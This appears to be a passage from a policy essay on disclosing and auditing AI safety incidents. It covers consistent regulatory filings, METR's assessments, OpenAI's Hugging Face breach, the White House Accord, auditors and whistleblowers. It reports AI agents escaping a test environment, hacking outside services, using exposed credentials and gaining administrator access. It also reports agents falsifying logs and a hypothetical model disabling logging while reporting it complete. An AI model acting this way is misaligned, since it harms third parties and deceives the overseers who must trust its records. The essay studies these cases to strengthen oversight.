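| Report to California, October 28 | "On October 12, an internal model disabled logging on one task and reported that its logs were complete. Our monitor did not flag this." | "On October 12, Heron, an unreleased model, switched off logging on one task during internal work and reported that the logs were complete. Staff found out on October 14 and restored them. We have found no harm. An annex explains how Heron did it and why our monitor missed it." |
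| Public web page, November 10 | "We have had no critical safety incidents with any deployed model. We log every action our models take." | "In October, an unreleased model switched off logging on one task during internal work and reported that the logs were complete. Staff found out two days later. We have found no harm. We have told California how the model did this, but are not publishing the method because others could copy it." |
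| 10-K, February | "Our models could evade our oversight. We continuously monitor all our AI systems." | "In October, an unreleased model switched off logging on one task during internal work and reported that the logs were complete. Staff found out two days later. We have found no harm, but the incident delayed the model's launch by three months. Similar incidents could cause longer delays, lawsuits or serious harm to others." |

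The other two documents are dangerous for the company because the original report to California was accurate and shows that the company knew by October 28 that a model had evaded its oversight. The 10-K's "could" is therefore a half-truth, and "continuously monitor all" is false. The first sentence on the web page is true only under SB 53's definition of "deployed", and the second is false. If California treated the web page and the 10-K as separate violations, the penalties could reach $2 million. Customers who relied on the web page might also have claims under consumer protection law.

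In the consistent version, all three documents give the same account of what happened, and none of them uses "all", "every" or "deployed". They still differ to suit their readers. California gets the method, investors get the effect on the business, and the public gets a notice that something has been left out.

Documents that agree when they are published can become inconsistent as the company learns more. Suppose that in December, engineers find two earlier occasions when Heron did the same thing. The report and the web page both say "one task", so both are now wrong. SB 53 allows a developer to send an amended report but doesn't require one. The company should correct both at once and put all three occasions in the 10-K.

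### A review procedure

Pao and colleagues recommend a shared review process, a common vocabulary, a search for overbroad words and written evidence for each claim. For a finding like Heron's, a company could do this in four steps:

1. **Keep one record of the facts.** Safety staff write down what happened, when they found out, what evidence they have and what they still don't know. They keep the attack method in a separate file with tighter access.
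2. **Use shared definitions.** A short glossary covers words such as "incident", "deploy" and "monitor", and notes where a law gives one of them a special meaning.
3. **Name an owner.** One person tracks every document that mentions the finding, answers notices about public records requests and has the authority to delay a filing.
4. **Check before each filing.** The owner compares the draft with the record and the earlier documents, and asks whether someone who read only this one would be misled. Someone from the safety team confirms the facts.

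The check must not cause the company to miss a deadline. New York allows only 72 hours for an incident report, so the first version may have to be short and state plainly what the company doesn't yet know.

### Whether legal review makes everything vague

The easiest way to make three documents consistent is to remove every detail that appears in only one of them. A lawyer is likely to be blamed for a wrong number but not for a missing one, so the report to California could shrink until it contains no more than the web page. Outsiders would never know, because the report is confidential. Pao and colleagues' advice could encourage this. They recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to measure against a formal definition. Such language protects the company but also makes the statements harder for readers to test.

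This is a serious objection, and a company's good intentions won't resolve it. Forms that require specific facts, like the questions suggested earlier for an SEC incident notice, would help most. SB 53 already requires California's incident form to cover the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. New York's office could use a similar form for quarterly summaries, with entries for the number of incidents, the monitor's catch rate and the longest time a failure went unnoticed.

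If safety staff write the confidential report first, the lawyers have to remove facts from it instead of deciding which to add. The company could require a written reason for each deletion and keep it with the record for five years. This would discourage most lawyers from removing a catch rate just because it looked bad.

Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of being frank with regulators by providing that extra detail in a confidential report is not, by itself, evidence that a shorter public statement was misleading. Courts would sometimes struggle to tell a missing detail from a half-truth, so the protection should not cover contradictions between the two documents. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because investors in a case like Cruise's could no longer use what a company told its regulators to show that it had misled investors.

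## Checking that a disclosure is complete and true

When a developer publishes test results for a model on sale, outsiders can rerun the tests, but they can't do that for Heron, the hypothetical unreleased model. A reader who doubts that Heron's monitor caught 88% of planted sabotage attempts has to rely on someone with access to the model, the company's records or its staff.

Four groups might have that access. Third-party assessors are outside organisations that examine models or records to judge a developer's claims. Auditors check whether a company's internal controls work as the company says. Government evaluators test models for officials. Whistleblowers are employees who report wrongdoing. The table gives a rough judgment of which faults in a report on Heron each group would catch.

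| Fault in the report | Assessor | Auditor of controls | Government evaluator | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a second unreleased model | Unlikely, if the company chooses what to share | Likely, from computing records | Unlikely, without a right to see records | Likely, if staff know what the report contains |
| It understates Heron's hacking ability | Likely, by testing Heron | Unlikely | Likely, by testing Heron | Possible |
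| It overstates how much code people review | Possible | Likely, by sampling the changes | Unlikely | Likely |
| The monitor's 88% comes from easy tests | Likely, by attacking the monitor | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Managers hid an incident | Unlikely | Possible, from incident records | Unlikely | Likely |

Assessors and government evaluators are good at judging a model the company shows them, but they may never hear of one it doesn't.

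### METR's trial of outside assessment

The best trial of third-party assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each let METR use its strongest internal models and read their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving.

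METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, then published a joint report. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose and saw a draft a week before publication, but they could not veto the joint report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

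METR assessed companies at a set time instead of waiting for one of them to release a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this much more promising for judging misalignment than the usual report on a single model at its release.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the trial without the public knowing, at any point before the company approved the use of its information. This could bias the results, because companies with bad results have the most reason to withdraw. METR could easily fix this by publishing the list of participants at the start.

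Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A criticism that METR published is therefore stronger evidence about a company than the absence of one.

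METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026 but had not published a report from one by December 5. Its website lists Amazon, which was not in the spring report, among the companies that have taken part in pilot risk assessments, so METR may have begun a second round or assessed Amazon separately. It has also done narrower work since the spring, including an October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

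Giving assessors this much access makes them attractive targets for attackers. METR, which holds secrets from four developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the agents were its own.

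That first statement mentioned a "pre-release model", which sounds like a future product. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The table shows other facts that came out slowly. Its dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

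| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Late May | August 26 |
| A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue | June 27 | August 26 |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 21 |
| Agents used exposed passwords or keys for accounts on four other services | July | July 28 |
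| Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | July 19 | August 5 |

Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, which is right if the count starts when the break-in began. OpenAI says its security team noticed unusual activity on July 19, after most of those days had passed, and linked it to Hugging Face on July 20. The company disclosed its role a day later.

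Outsiders still had good reason to complain about the first accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more detail, and that OpenAI's first post did not describe everything its models had done. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the long report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI did not publish its full 37-page technical report until five weeks after the first statement.

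In September, ARI and other groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The public record supports a narrower charge, that OpenAI's early accounts were incomplete and that the company did not respond adequately to the warnings its staff saw in May. But nothing published so far shows that its leaders knew about the Hugging Face attack before July 20 and hid it. This could change, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

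Other companies had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed outside systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A company that has reported no incidents may not have looked for them, as Anthropic hadn't before the news from OpenAI.

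### Who set the terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, who spent six days at its offices and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

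OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) gives them as July 7 to July 13. METR gives June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records it read were from July 7 or later. Either way, the investigation left out the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs. The investigators could explain the agents' behavior, but could not judge whether managers should have stopped them sooner.

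OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, much as each company could redact its own from METR's joint report in the spring. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

These terms were still much better than no outside investigation. METR says that OpenAI answered its questions openly and twice invited the team back, once to give it a more complete set of records. METR also worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this affected some of its editing. A law that gave investigators access after a serious incident would remove much of that pressure. METR has asked for less than such a law. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least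 review the company's investigation.

### The White House Accord

Outside checks may soon become more common. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Because monitoring begins during training, the accord can cover a model that a company never releases.

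*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed on in December. By December 31, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

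The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could hire one on December 31 and meet its commitment before the auditor had examined anything. It could also hire the auditor a month before it had any minimum standards to audit. Because the auditor reports to the board committee, the public may never read the findings.

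### What an AI auditor would test

The accord resembles the rules for financial controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under these rules, the managers of a listed company must assess each year whether its controls would prevent or catch serious errors in its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives its own opinion. If there is a reasonable chance that the controls would miss a material error, the company has a "material weakness" and must tell investors.

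Financial auditors have what AI auditors still lack: a common definition of failure, detailed standards for testing, and a public board that inspects firms that audit listed companies. The law also limits what else these firms can sell to a client, because Enron's auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. An AI auditor hired under the accord could work to any standard the company accepted.

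To check that a report on internal models is complete, an auditor could start with the developer's computing records. If the developer's chips ran for a total of 10 million hours last quarter and the models in the report account for 9.2 million, the auditor would ask what used the other 800,000. It might be routine data processing or a model missing from the report.

The auditor should then compare the work that models do with the work that the company monitors. This would probably have exposed a serious gap at OpenAI. The company had systems that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

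Some published figures are easy to test by sampling. Heron's developer claims that a person reviews 94% of changes to its training code. If that is true, an auditor who picks 200 changes at random should find about 12 with no review. Finding 25 would be strong evidence that the figure is too high. The auditor would also have to read some of the reviews, because a reviewer can approve a change within seconds without checking it properly.

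Auditors should also test whether a company responds to problems the way it promised. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An auditor could compare the times of past alerts and pauses, then set off a test alert on a weekend night.

Random sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If 1% of Heron's runs last more than a day, a random sample of 100 runs has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. If Heron switched off its logs in one run out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have a 1% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore examine all the longest runs and every gap in the logs, and use random samples for the rest.

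They also can't assume that the logs are accurate. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, apparently as experiments. Many agents also wanted to edit or delete their records afterwards. METR saw no case where they succeeded but could not rule it out. Financial auditors also have to worry about forged records, but here the models under review can falsify the records themselves. Companies should keep a copy of the logs where no model can change it.

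There may also be too much for people to read. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making several mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied. Using a model from a different developer would help, as long as people also checked a sample of its work.

Even a good audit of Heron's controls can show only that the company does what it says it does, not that Heron is safe. Similarly, an auditor who approves a company's financial controls isn't promising that the company will make money. Someone else still has to judge whether what the company does is enough.

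### What government evaluators can see

Officials can test a model against threats they can't discuss with a private assessor. But their access in the United States is mostly voluntary and tied to release. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). With a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which was used internally for 42 days, officials who took the full month would start on day 12. They might never see a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release.

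Separate agreements can fill some of the gap. AI Law Wiki (2026) lists testing agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to access Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026). That was almost eight weeks after the public announcement. Some pending federal bills would give government evaluators firmer access.

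The public learns little from these tests. The law firm Linklaters notes that the NSA's process for deciding which models qualify under the June order is classified. If officials publish nothing about a model, an outsider can't tell whether it passed, was too weak to qualify or was never tested. Agencies could at least publish how many unreleased models they tested each year and how often the results contradicted a developer's report.

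### Employees who report a problem

An employee can reveal what a company has kept out of every record it gives outsiders. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The company can't punish them for making such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

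If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel.

These protections leave out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. An engineer who finds Heron's missing logs while fixing a data pipeline may not count as safety staff, and contractors aren't covered because they aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law.

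The SEC's whistleblower rules cover more people, and the agency can pay them. Nobody may stop a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, even by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. If Heron's developer paid $20 million for hiding the October incident from investors, the award would be $2 million to $6 million. But a company that accurately describes a dangerous model hasn't misled investors, so there would be no award for reporting the danger. Employees get the SEC's strongest protection against retaliation only if they report to the agency itself, though staff at listed companies have some protection when they report internally.

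Neither set of rules protects someone who goes to a journalist, as the AI company employees who spoke to Mills did. Their accounts are good evidence that staff are worried about unreleased models, but weaker evidence that any particular company has filed a false report.

Employees also can't report a false statement if they haven't read it. California keeps the quarterly summaries of internal risk confidential, so the engineers who know the most about Heron may not know what their company told the state. Developers should let all their safety staff read these summaries before filing them. This would cost almost nothing, and lawmakers could require it.

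### Signs of an unreliable report

Most readers have no access to models, logs or staff, but they can compare a report with the company's earlier statements and with what other people have published. None of the following signs proves that a report is false, but several together are a good reason to ask questions.

- The company gives the date it identified an incident but not the date staff first saw something odd. At OpenAI, those dates were almost two months apart.
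- It names an outside reviewer but doesn't explain who chose the questions and the dates, who could delete passages, or whether the reviewer saw the final report.
- It describes a safeguard without giving its coverage. "We monitor our agents" could come from a company that monitors coding agents and ignores the ones it is testing for hacking ability.
- A figure from the last report has disappeared, or the company now measures it differently and doesn't give the old version too.
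- The description of a model changes between statements, as when OpenAI's "pre-release model" became a prototype it had never meant to release. There may be an innocent explanation, but the reader should check which of the company's promises still apply to it.
- The company uses AI agents heavily and reports no incidents. At anything like Anthropic's billion agent decisions a month, a count of zero probably means that the company defines incidents too narrowly or isn't finding them.
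- Bad news keeps coming from victims, journalists or rivals before it comes from the company.
- Nearly every correction makes the problem bigger. This is normal within a single investigation, because people find more as they look. If it happens in one incident after another, the company's first accounts are probably too optimistic.
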